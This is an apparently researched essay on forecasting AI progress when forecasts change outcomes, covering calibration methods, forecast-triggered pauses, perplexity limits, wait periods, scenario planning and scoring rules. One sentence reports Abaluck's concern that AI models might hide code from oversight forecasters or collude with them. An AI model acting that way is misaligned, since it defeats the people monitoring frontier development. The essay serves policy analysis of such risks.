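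In the running example, the first range runs from 53 to 311 hours. After a miss, the working rate is 0.16, which would widen the range for the same forecast to 48 to 339 hours. If k is −0.5 and the forecaster keeps publishing a median of 7, the working rate eventually settles around 0.15, where the range covers 80% of outcomes. But the method never moves the centre, so most misses still fall on the low side. A forecaster can reduce this problem by adjusting the two ends separately, with a target miss rate of 10% for each.

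The guarantee holds whatever produces the outcomes, and recipients may see the range before they act. When the working rate falls below 0, the range includes every possible outcome, so the next result must be a hit and the rate rises again. When it exceeds 1, the range is empty and the next result must be a miss. The rate can therefore never go far outside the interval from 0 to 1, which limits how far total misses can depart from the target. If a₁ is the starting rate, the gap between the actual and target miss rates after T forecasts is at most

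(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + step)/(T × step)

Starting from 0.2, the bound is 0.85/(0.05T), or 17/T. After 200 forecasts the gap is at most 8.5 percentage points, so the actual miss rate is between 11.5% and 28.5%. After 12 quarterly forecasts the bound is 142 percentage points, which rules nothing out because no miss rate can differ from 20% by more than 80 points.

A larger step improves the guarantee but can make the ranges less useful. With a step of 0.5, the bound after 12 forecasts falls to 0.22. But if the first outcome falls outside its range, the working rate drops to −0.2, and with normally distributed shocks the next three ranges include every possible outcome. Gibbs and Candès describe the choice of step as a trade-off between adapting quickly and keeping the ranges stable.

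A test of the method on daily share-price volatility used a step of only 0.005 and a target coverage of 90%. The method did well on all 12 stocks, while a version with a fixed miss rate failed badly on some of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Each forecast drew on the previous 1,250 trading days, or about five years. A quarterly AI forecaster would need more than 300 years to collect that many outcomes.

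The guarantee also promises coverage only on average over the whole series of forecasts, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the ordinary conformal guarantee. For example, if a regulator pauses development one year in five, a published range that is wrong in every year with a pause and right in every other year still has exactly 80% coverage. Perdomo and Recht describe methods that check coverage separately for chosen groups of cases, such as years with and without a pause, but each group then needs enough forecasts of its own.

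The table gives the largest gap each guarantee allows. It shows how soon each guarantee becomes useful, but not which method is most accurate, because the rows measure different things.

| Method and what the gap measures | 12 forecasts | 200 forecasts | 10,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last outcome: average forecast against average outcome | 0.083 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Combining three models: extra squared error over the best model | 0.046 | 0.003 | 0.00005 |
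| Adaptive conformal inference, step 0.05: actual against target miss rate | 1.42 | 0.085 | 0.0017 |
| Perdomo's stored rules: average forecast against average outcome in new cases, at 95% confidence | 2.29 | 0.56 | 0.079 |

### Calibrated forecasts that are useless or harmful

A forecaster can easily be calibrated without saying anything useful. If an event happens half the time, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated. Perdomo and Recht give a more extreme example for ranges. A forecaster can achieve exactly 80% coverage without looking at any data by publishing a range that includes every possible outcome four times out of five and an empty range the rest of the time.

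Perdomo proves that a calibrated forecast can explain none of the variation in outcomes. The proof uses an event whose true chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no fixed forecast is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a number very slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts make the event as unpredictable as a coin toss, and their squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster always publishes 0%, the event happens 1% of the time and the squared error is only 0.01. Always publishing 100% does equally well.

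The forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, but the first nearly always prevents the event and the second nearly always causes it. If the event is a dangerous race between laboratories, the choice between them matters far more than the squared error.

Methods that learn from errors can leave such a choice to chance. In the earlier example, where a forecast of either 7 or 8 would prove correct, a forecaster who happens to start at 8 sets off the race and then has no average error to correct.

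Defensive forecasting gives the forecaster a good record but creates another problem for the regulator with the 20% threshold. The regulator pauses the industry in nearly half of all cases because of uninformative differences between forecasts. The two conditional probabilities would be more useful to the regulator.

Fybish and Susnjak describe two attitudes to this influence and the philosopher Khosrowi's objections to both. Forecasters can try to cancel their influence by modelling the response, but they may then lose its benefits, such as a warning that prevents harm. They can instead welcome the influence and choose forecasts for their effects, but then their values shape the forecasts, and readers have reason to stop trusting them. An AI forecaster who publishes 7 instead of 8 to prevent a race faces the second objection even though 7 is accurate. Publishing both numbers as conditional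 forecasts, one with a race and one without, removes most of the difficulty because the forecaster doesn't have to choose between them in secret.

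## Using forecasts and trend measures as triggers for policy

Some forecasts are made only to prompt a response, as when someone warns of a catastrophe so that a regulator will prevent it. A government can write rules that require it to act on a forecast, to act when a measured quantity reaches a set level, or to prepare for several futures without deciding how likely each one is.

### Pausing development when a forecast passes a threshold

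In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes a rule of the first kind. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models as forecasters, with read-only access to every leading laboratory's code, training runs and research notes. Each model would separately estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the laboratories' current and planned research continues. If the estimated chance passed a threshold, the agency would halt frontier development and human auditors would examine its safety. The halt would end once the forecast chance of disaster if development resumed had fallen for a fixed period.

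Abaluck prefers forecasts to tests of what models can already do, because a test may measure the wrong ability or detect the right one too late. He wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In his example, forecasters suppose that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. They then estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 and that access to the model is a substantial cause.

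AI models may not yet forecast well enough for their forecasts to trigger policy. Abaluck finds that the best models on ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, now roughly match the median member of the public but remain worse than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy. He would therefore add superforecasters' estimates until the models catch up, and test the models on frequent events such as release dates and benchmark results. Success on those questions would be only indirect evidence that the models can forecast disasters that have never happened.

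### When policy cancels the forecast harm

Economists in the 1990s examined a similar rule for central banks, under which a bank adjusts interest rates until private forecasts of inflation equal its target. *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) showed that if a bank follows this rule strictly, there is typically no equilibrium in which the forecasts are correct given the policy they lead to.

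The running example shows why. Let s be the average outcome if the regulator does nothing. Forecasters know s, but the regulator sees only the published forecast F. The regulator wants to hold the outcome at 6 (64 hours), so for each doubling by which F exceeds 6, it changes growth by k doublings, with k negative. A correct forecast satisfies

F = s + k(F − 6)

which gives

F − 6 = (s − 6)/(1 − k)

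As the response becomes stronger, the forecast moves towards 6 whatever the value of s.

| Response | Forecast if s = 7 | Forecast if s = 8 | Growth removed in each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = −1 | 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 or 1 |
| k = −9 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 0.9 or 1.8 |
| k = −99 | 6.01 | 6.02 | 0.99 or 1.98 |
| Complete offset | 6 | 6 | Should be 1 or 2, but the regulator cannot tell which |

With k = −99, the regulator has to distinguish a forecast of 6.01 from one of 6.02 to learn whether AI would otherwise reach 128 hours or 256. If forecasters round to one decimal place, they publish 6.0 in both cases, the regulator does nothing, and the harm occurs. With a complete offset, even an unrounded forecast contains no information. Forecasters would also have little reason to do research, since anyone could match the best record by always publishing 6.

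Bernanke and Woodford also found that rules based on forecasts often allow several equilibria, so expectations can move the economy for no underlying reason. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

A milder response partly avoids the difficulty. If the regulator knows that k = −1, it can infer from a forecast of 6.5 that s = 7, but the outcome then exceeds its target by half a doubling. Asking forecasters to predict how much restraint the regulator will impose would not help, because if the regulator imposes whatever they predict, every prediction comes true.

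The better fix is to ask forecasters for s itself, the harm that would follow if nobody acted. Abaluck's forecasts come close to this because they assume research continues. Such forecasts would be 7 or 8 however firmly the regulator responded, so the difference between the two cases would remain visible.

The same assumption makes his rule for ending a pause workable. Under the earlier rule, development pauses whenever the chance of the horizon exceeding 167 hours within a year is above 20%. An agency that used the plain forecast would see a 35% chance, pause development, see the chance fall to 3%, lift the pause, and see the chance return to 35%. An agency that forecast what would happen if development resumed would keep getting 35% and leave the pause in place.

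The forecast probability might stay at 35% forever, though, because the horizon can still grow at its old rate after a pause. The trigger therefore has to be the chance of harm, as in Abaluck's plan, rather than the chance of reaching some capability. Better safeguards can lower the chance of harm during a pause, but it can also rise if laboratories accumulate chips and methods to use all at once when the pause ends.

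Forecasters should also word the condition carefully, estimating what would happen if the laboratory released the model and the agency did not intervene. Suppose one new model in five is dangerous, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and the agency's audits stop every dangerous model before release. The chance of disaster given that a model is released is then zero, but without audits it would be 2%. An agency that took the zero as proof that audits were unnecessary, and stopped them, would bring back the 2% risk.

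Abaluck accepts that laboratories will change their behaviour to avoid a shutdown, and he intends the rule to make them take more care. He would impose heavy penalties on those that hide information from the forecasters, including loss of permission to train models and criminal charges. Concealment is still the rule's main weakness, because every worrying research note can harm the laboratory that writes it. Abaluck also worries that AI models might hide code from the forecasters or collude with them, and he would keep secret which models the agency uses.

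He leaves the threshold to later work, but says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. One of his suggestions for combining several risks is to use the highest. If the estimates are noisy, the highest is often too high by chance, so false alarms become more common as the agency adds risks to its list.

### A limit on perplexity

Regulators can act when a measurement reaches a given level, so that they don't have to forecast at the time of the decision. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure for this purpose in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

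A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If a test text has N tokens and the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came in position i, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

*Perplexity* is e raised to that power. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing among, so lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced important results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 across the three models.

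Pachocki defends the measure by arguing that laboratories build most of a model's general ability in pretraining, and that benchmarks go out of date while perplexity keeps falling. Perplexity also reflects gains from more efficient methods, which a limit on compute alone would have missed. He expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones, and he says nobody could have known in advance what earlier models would be able to do at a given level. Developers would therefore still rely on a forecast when choosing a limit in that range.

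Much AI progress does not show up in perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in that period came mainly from training after pretraining. METR's time-horizon estimates doubled almost six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would probably have allowed nearly all of that growth. Pachocki himself lists this among the measure's weaknesses.

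Perplexity is also difficult to compare across laboratories. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, notes that it depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If two equally good models each have a total log loss of 200 on the same text, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but not the effect of differences in training data. The Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* that OpenAI measures perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code, which the model did not see in training. A rival's model might do worse on that sample only because it has seen less code in OpenAI's style.

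In most cases of Goodhart's law, developers try to raise a score, but a perplexity limit would give them a reason to score worse. A laboratory could leave code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later, or move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. An outside body would need to keep a secret and varied test text, run the tests itself and also measure what models can do after all their training, and no such arrangement exists. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki's one example of a milestone is a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

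If laboratories kept to a limit of 0.70, later data would show perplexity levelling off just above it. A forecaster would be wrong to treat this as a natural plateau, because the limit would have caused it and ability could keep rising through later training. When developers reached the milestone and relaxed the limit, perplexity might drop suddenly as they used methods they had saved up. Forecasters could no longer safely rely on the old relationship between perplexity and the time horizon.

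Perplexity also has a floor because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Perplexity improvements could therefore slow steadily while model capabilities advance at a steady or even faster pace.

### A wait before a model helps build its successors

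According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Dario Amodei recommends a 60-to-90-day period in which developers may not use a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that researchers would use the time for safety tests and better security. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. Amodei considers an outright pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

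How much the wait would slow progress depends on how much laboratories need the newest model. In the running example, suppose a new generation takes six months to build and adds 1.5 doublings, which gives the usual 3 doublings a year. If the newest model makes research 20% faster than the previous one, researchers who go back to the older model for 90 days lose 15 days of progress. If they can do nothing without the newest model, they lose all 90 days.

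| Wait | Growth and one-year horizon if the older model can do the work | If research stops during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.96 doublings, 125 hours | 2.79 doublings, 110 hours |
| 60 days | 2.84 doublings, 115 hours | 2.26 doublings, 77 hours |
| 90 days | 2.77 doublings, 109 hours | 2.01 doublings, 64 hours |

The wait slows progress more as AI contributes more to its own development. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would delay each generation by 45 days instead of 15. This makes the wait attractive as a safety rule, because the regulator doesn't have to predict when AI research will accelerate. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and that a qualified agency could extend it.

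Laboratories could evade a badly defined waiting period. If the waiting period starts when training ends, a laboratory could use an unfinished version of the model in its research, or declare training finished early and keep improving the model during the wait. It could also release many small updates and claim that none advances the frontier. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own 14-day rule, and a law with the same exemption would tempt companies to describe ordinary research as safety research.

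The definition of the frontier also affects competition. If only models better than every existing one have to wait, a rival whose model equals the leader's could use it immediately, and the leader would lose part of the advantage of being first. A fixed capability threshold would treat both companies alike, although it would need regular revision.

Outsiders cannot see how a company uses its models internally, so someone inside would have to check. Amodei's plan includes evaluators with access similar to employees', who could inspect computer logs and interview staff. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests. It also says the law could block training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits unless its safeguards have improved to match. This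 rule is closer to Pachocki's because its effect depends on the state of safety work, while a waiting period ends on schedule unless someone extends it.

A mandatory wait would delay every generation equally, so laboratories would have reason to build fewer generations and make each one larger. The record would then show longer flat periods and bigger jumps, and a forecaster who fitted a random walk to it would estimate larger shocks. Forecasters would need to know when laboratories finished each model and began using it for research, as well as when they released it.

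### Preparing for several futures

*Robust decision-making* starts from possible plans instead of a forecast. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out the approach for long-term policy. Analysts use computer models to test each plan under a very large number of assumptions about the future. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan fails, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well across many futures, even if another plan would be better in the most likely one.

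Policymakers can compare plans by *regret*, the difference between a plan's cost in some future and the cost of the best plan for that future. Suppose a government must decide how much capacity to build for inspecting AI laboratories. The costs below are invented and include both spending and damage.

| Plan | Slowdown, 45 hours | Baseline, 128 hours | Race, 256 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 300 |
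| Small team that can grow | 15 | 45 | 150 |
| Full inspectorate | 40 | 40 | 60 |

If the government considers only the slowdown and the baseline, the small team has the lowest maximum regret. It costs 15 more than the best plan in a slowdown and 5 more in the baseline, so its maximum regret is 15, compared with 40 for the full inspectorate and 60 for waiting.

An *adaptive plan* adds instructions for changing course. *Adaptive policies, policy analysis, and policy-making* (Walker, Rahman and Cave, 2001) distinguishes *signposts*, the quantities that planners monitor, from *triggers*, the values at which they act. For example, planners for London's Thames Estuary 2100 flood plan monitor sea level and other indicators so that they can bring major decisions forward or delay them. For AI, a government could start with the small team and expand it when the time horizon, data-centre construction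 or AI's share of laboratory research reaches a set value.

Choosing that value still requires a forecast. Suppose the team needs six months to grow and must be ready before the horizon reaches 167 hours. At a steady 3 doublings a year, the horizon would grow by 1.5 doublings in six months, so a trigger at 59 hours would leave just enough time. With shocks, there would be a 59% chance that the horizon reached 167 hours before the team was ready. To reduce that chance to about 10%, the government would have to act at about 29 hours. The two triggers are one doubling apart, less than half the width of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5.

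In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to set triggers for reassessment. Crossing one starts a review but doesn't automatically impose a policy. Laboratories gain less by manipulating one indicator if the reviewers will also look at other evidence, and a false alarm wastes some officials' time instead of halting an industry. The drawback is that the reviewers may decide to do nothing. A deadline and a duty to publish their reasons would make inaction harder to hide.

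Revising the triggers creates a similar problem. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends early and imperfect commitments by AI companies to take particular precautions if their models gain particular capabilities. He expects companies to improve these commitments as they learn, and suggests that critics look at how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the questions they left open. This suits a field where early thresholds will often be wrong. But a company that writes its own threshold can also raise it as its models get close, so critics should also check whether each revision raises or lowers the threshold.

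### Whether planners can do without probabilities

Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, describe three kinds of uncertainty about the climate, the third of which is also a reason for caution about AI forecasts. The first two come from incomplete knowledge and natural variation. The third, which they call human reflexive uncertainty, arises because people respond to what they learn about the future. For example, climate projections may lead governments to cut emissions, which would change the climate being projected. They consider this kind of uncertainty largely intractable for prediction. Further research can improve a climate model, but it cannot find a fixed probability for choices that people will make partly in response to the research.

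They concluded that the usefulness of probabilities for climate adaptation depends on the decision, the period and the people involved, and they saw promise in combining scenarios with conditional probabilities. A town planning a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions, so it can treat other people's choices as part of its uncertainty. Similarly, a small country planning for AI can use an outside forecast of whether Washington will order a pause, though the same forecast is less useful to officials in Washington.

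The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that experts should say how likely their scenarios are, because otherwise policymakers will make their own guesses, probably with less knowledge. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), Grübler and Nakicenovic replied that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated observation, which has no equivalent in the study of social development.

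Schneider's point applies even to planners who never state a probability. In the inspection example with two futures, the small team has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of the baseline is between 21% and 83%. A government that wants to minimise expected cost and chooses the small team is therefore acting as if the chance is in that range. Because the range is wide, officials with very different forecasts could still agree on the small team, which is the practical strength of the robust approach.

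Choosing which futures to list also involves a judgement about probability. If the government adds the race to its list, the small team's maximum regret rises to 90, and the full inspectorate becomes the best choice, with a maximum regret of 40. The rule gives this answer even if a race has only one chance in a thousand. If the other two futures are equally likely, the full inspectorate has a lower expected cost than the small team only when the chance of a race is above 10%. Planners who leave out the race because it seems too unlikely are judging its probability, as are those who include it but leave out even stranger futures. Planners can avoid false precision by publishing the 10% figure and asking whether a race is more or less likely than that.

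## Scoring forecasts that may have changed the outcome

In the running example, suppose the forecaster predicts a time horizon of 7 (128 hours) after one year, and the actual value is 5.5 (45 hours). Three explanations would leave this same published record. The model may have assumed a drift of 3 doublings a year when the true drift was 1.5. The forecaster may have been unlucky, since a result this low has a 7% chance even with the right drift. Or readers may have heeded the warning and halted frontier development for six months.

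A forecaster whose warning doesn't come true can always say that people averted the danger. The claim needs evidence that somebody acted and that the action was large enough to explain the miss. If nobody paused, an outcome of 5.5 is about three times as likely under a rival model with a drift of 1.5 as under the forecaster's model. If every developer halted for six months, the forecaster's model predicts 5.5 and the rival predicts 4.75, so the same outcome favours the forecaster's model, but only by 1.3 to 1. A six-week halt would remove only 0.35 doublings, leaving 1.15 of the 1.5-doubling shortfall unexplained.

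Correct forecasts need the same scrutiny, because a forecast that overestimates the drift can come true by speeding the laboratories up.

Forecasters may also have a motive to leave unclear whether their predictions account for society's response. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists fear that including countermeasures in their predictions would weaken the worry that drives those countermeasures. It also mentions Stefan Schubert's term *sleepwalk bias*, the tendency to underestimate how much society will adapt. A forecaster with this bias would repeatedly miss in the same direction and could describe every miss as a successful warning.

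### What to record before and after

Before publication, the forecaster should write down:

1. The condition, such as "no developer halts training for more than four weeks", and who will judge whether it held.
2. The baseline distribution, and a separate distribution for each other branch.
3. The expected response: the probability of each branch, who would act, how soon, and how far they would move the outcome.
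4. The measure, including the version of the test suite, the date of the reading and the likely measurement error.

Afterwards, someone other than the forecaster decides which branch occurred, preferably before seeing the outcome. The judge scores only the distribution for that branch and, separately, the probability the forecaster gave to that branch. The second score limits how far a forecaster can excuse a miss by blaming an event such as a pause. If a pause occurred, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance gets a squared error of 0.81 on that probability, compared with 0.25 for someone who gave it even odds.

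The judge can then split the gap between the baseline and the measured outcome. Suppose there is a six-month pause, the first measurement is 5.2 (37 hours), and a later measurement on better tasks is 5.7 (52 hours).

| Part of the error | Calculation | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Pause forecast minus baseline: 5.5 − 7 | −1.5 |
| Trend, including luck | Better measurement minus pause forecast: 5.7 − 5.5 | +0.2 |
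| Measurement | First measurement minus better one: 5.2 − 5.7 | −0.5 |
| Total | 5.2 − 7 | −1.8 |

The response estimate is the least certain part, because it comes from the forecaster's own model of a pause. If laboratories kept improving their methods during the halt and it removed only one doubling, the trend error would be −0.3 instead of +0.2. Records of which training runs stopped, and for how long, would help check the estimate. One year of data is also too little to distinguish a wrong drift from bad luck.

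The accuracy score is the same whether or not the forecast caused the pause. Causation matters only if the forecaster claims credit for the warning, and supporting that claim requires the kind of evidence historians use to explain decisions.

### Precedents in climate science and epidemiology

Climate scientists already separate errors about human behaviour from errors about the system they model. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with observations up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. The paper then compared the warming per unit of *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors, so that a wrong guess about emissions didn't count against a model's physics. On this measure, 14 of the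 17 projections were consistent with observations.

Correcting a climate projection for actual forcing can also count against it. A 1970 projection had the temperature about right but failed after this correction. Several other early models produced too much warming for a given forcing, but still projected temperature well because they left out every influence except carbon dioxide. An AI forecaster could similarly compare predicted and actual progress per doubling of research compute. The method works less well after a sudden change. One of three scenarios from a 1988 climate model assumed roughly constant forcing after 2000, and it failed the corrected test although the other two passed.

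Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, came closer to scoring branches. The hub had published 14 rounds of projections, nearly all with four scenarios each. The researchers dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant had become dominant, then kept the scenarios closest to what had happened, which left 31% of the original scenario-weeks. Even there, the hub's combined 95% intervals contained only about 79% of outcomes and a typical single model's contained about 40%, so wrong assumptions can't fully explain the modellers' overconfidence.

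The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before a new variant made their assumptions wrong. AI forecasters should expect the conditions in their forecasts to stop holding too. They should also set in advance the rule for choosing the relevant branch, because setting it afterwards, as Howerton and colleagues did, leaves more room for judgement.

### How ordinary scoring rewards a false forecast

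The protocol assumes that forecasters report what they believe. But if they care about their scores, scoring only the branch that occurred gives them a reason to misreport their beliefs.

Boeken and colleagues show this with the *Brier score*, defined here as the negative of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so higher is better. In their example, a decision-maker wants an event to happen and can choose between two actions. The event has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B. The decision-maker takes whichever action has the higher forecast.

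An honest forecaster reports 50% and 25%. The decision-maker takes A, and the expected score is −0.25, because a forecast of 50% is always off by half. A dishonest forecaster reports 20% for A and 25% for B. The decision-maker takes B, and the expected score is

−0.25 × 0.75² − 0.75 × 0.25² = −0.1875

or about −0.19. The lie about A improves the score by steering the decision towards an easier case, and nobody ever tests it. It also halves the chance of the event that the decision-maker wanted.

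AI forecasts can create the same incentive. In the running example, the horizon has a 35% chance of exceeding 167 hours without a pause and a 3% chance with one. Suppose the regulator orders a pause only if the no-pause forecast is above 40%. Honest forecasts lead to no pause and an expected score of −0.23. If the forecaster exaggerates the danger by reporting 41% instead, the regulator pauses development and the expected score rises to −0.03.

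Boeken and colleagues prove that the problem is general, arising even when their existence theorem guarantees a correct conditional forecast. An ordinary score fails if a slightly wrong forecast of an easy case can score higher than a correct forecast of a hard one. Under the Brier score, for example, reporting 20% for an event with a 10% chance scores −0.10 on average, while correctly reporting 50% scores −0.25. In some worlds, every roughly honest forecast then leads to the hard case, so the forecaster scores higher by misreporting. In those worlds, even the forecast for the action taken can be false.

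### Four remedies

The first remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. The forecaster and decision-maker then want the same action, but the forecaster would get the same reward for any wrong forecast that led to that action. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a standard accuracy score, scaled down so that it can never outweigh the difference in value between two actions.

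A second approach is to stop penalising forecasters for unpredictable events. The expected squared error of a forecast f for an event with true probability p is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's mistake and the second is the event's own unpredictability. If n outcomes follow the same action and a share p̂ of them are 1, the judge can estimate the mistake alone as

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

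Forecasters then gain nothing by steering towards easy cases. The formula divides by n − 1, so it needs at least two outcomes for each action taken.

The decision-maker can also choose at random, giving every action some chance, and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. The forecasts for all actions then count equally in expectation. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a market whose prices determine a decision strictly rewards honesty only if the decision-maker randomises in this way.

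The fourth remedy makes forecasters compete. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes giving each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster who steers the decision toward an action whose outcome is easier to predict raises everyone's score equally, and so gains no advantage. The decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action, so one forecaster cannot rule out a good action by being too pessimistic about it.

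The table applies each method to the two-action example. The reward for a good decision is 1 if the event happens, plus 0.2 times an accuracy score between 0 and 1. In the last row, the forecaster competes with one honest rival.

| Method | Expected score if honest | Expected score after reporting 20% for A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier score | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Reward for a good decision, plus accuracy | 0.65 | 0.41 |
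| Estimated mistake only | 0 | 0 |
| Random decision, weighted score | −0.44 | −0.53 |
| Competition | 0 | −0.09 |

Estimating the mistake removes the gain from lying but doesn't punish the lie, because the forecast for B was correct.

### Which remedies work for an event that happens once

The AI frontier will have only one outcome in 2027, so nobody can observe two outcomes under the same policy. The second method therefore can't be used for the main question, but it could work for groups of similar smaller questions, such as on how many of 20 comparable benchmarks AI systems exceed a given score.

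Randomising works in principle for a single decision, but a government would have to decide at random whether to pause an industry. If it gave the worse option a 1% chance and that option came up, it would also have to multiply the forecaster's score by 100. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random, or that they know the exact probability of each action they might take.

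Two papers propose ways to avoid random decisions. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* has experts report at the same time without seeing one another's reports. Each expert is then unsure what the decision will be, which can have the same effect as randomising. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores experts on observable stand-ins for the consequences of each action, so that the score doesn't depend on the decision. For AI, the stand-in would have to be something a pause doesn't affect, and it would be hard to find one that still reveals much about how AI would progress without a pause.

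Rewarding good decisions works when only one outcome is observed, but people must first agree on how good each possible outcome would be. Labs and governments disagree about whether another doubling of the time horizon would be beneficial or dangerous. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes the decision-maker's values or ability to report honestly.

Competition between forecasters looks the most practical for AI. It needs neither repeated events nor a shared view of what is good, and the decision-maker can choose the best action. But its guarantee assumes that the forecasters know the same facts and care only about their scores. A laboratory employee with shares in the company, or a campaigner for a pause, would have other reasons to influence the decision. The experiments behind it also used a toy environment. An ordinary prize for the best forecaster is not a substitute,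 because winner-take-all contests push forecasters towards extreme predictions, according to work by Witkowski and colleagues cited in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026).

### Incentives to avoid the self-consistent forecast

A forecaster who publishes one unconditional probability may also be tempted to publish a forecast that isn't self-consistent, meaning that it won't match the outcome's probability once readers respond. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the forecaster knows how readers will respond and wants the highest expected score. It proves that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast where another forecast scores better. If the response varies smoothly with the forecast and is drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities,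 the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, apart from forecasts that rule out some outcome completely.

This happens because a proper score is flat at its peak. Moving slightly away from the self-consistent forecast barely reduces accuracy but can make the outcome noticeably easier to predict. The biased coin described earlier is an example.

For yes-or-no questions under the Brier score, the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. The coin's best-scoring forecast was 66.7% and the strength of the influence was 0.2, so the limit was 0.2 × 16.7, or 3.3 percentage points, which equals the actual gap. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the two sets of probabilities was 0.10. Stronger influence tended to produce larger gaps,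 but the correlation was only 0.31.

For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and one that stays accurate after people respond to it as small as desired, if the judge knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. But the penalties for error then vary enormously with the probability. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. No proper scoring rule can make the gap as small as desired for questions with three or more outcomes.

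They find prediction markets more promising. If each trader has little weight in the market, none can gain much by moving the outcome, and in their model the market price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast. This result applies better to a market with many small traders than to one dominated by a famous forecaster whose trades others copy.

### Errors that came too early for a response

Several AI forecasts can now be scored. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%. A single scenario has no probabilities, so these figures compare its pace with actual progress but don't measure its calibration.

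*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year. The best actual score was 74.5%. A response to the forecast is unlikely to explain the shortfall, because a laboratory that read it would have had only a few months to change its models. If laboratories had held back, their spending should also have slowed early, but compute growth was mostly on pace, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

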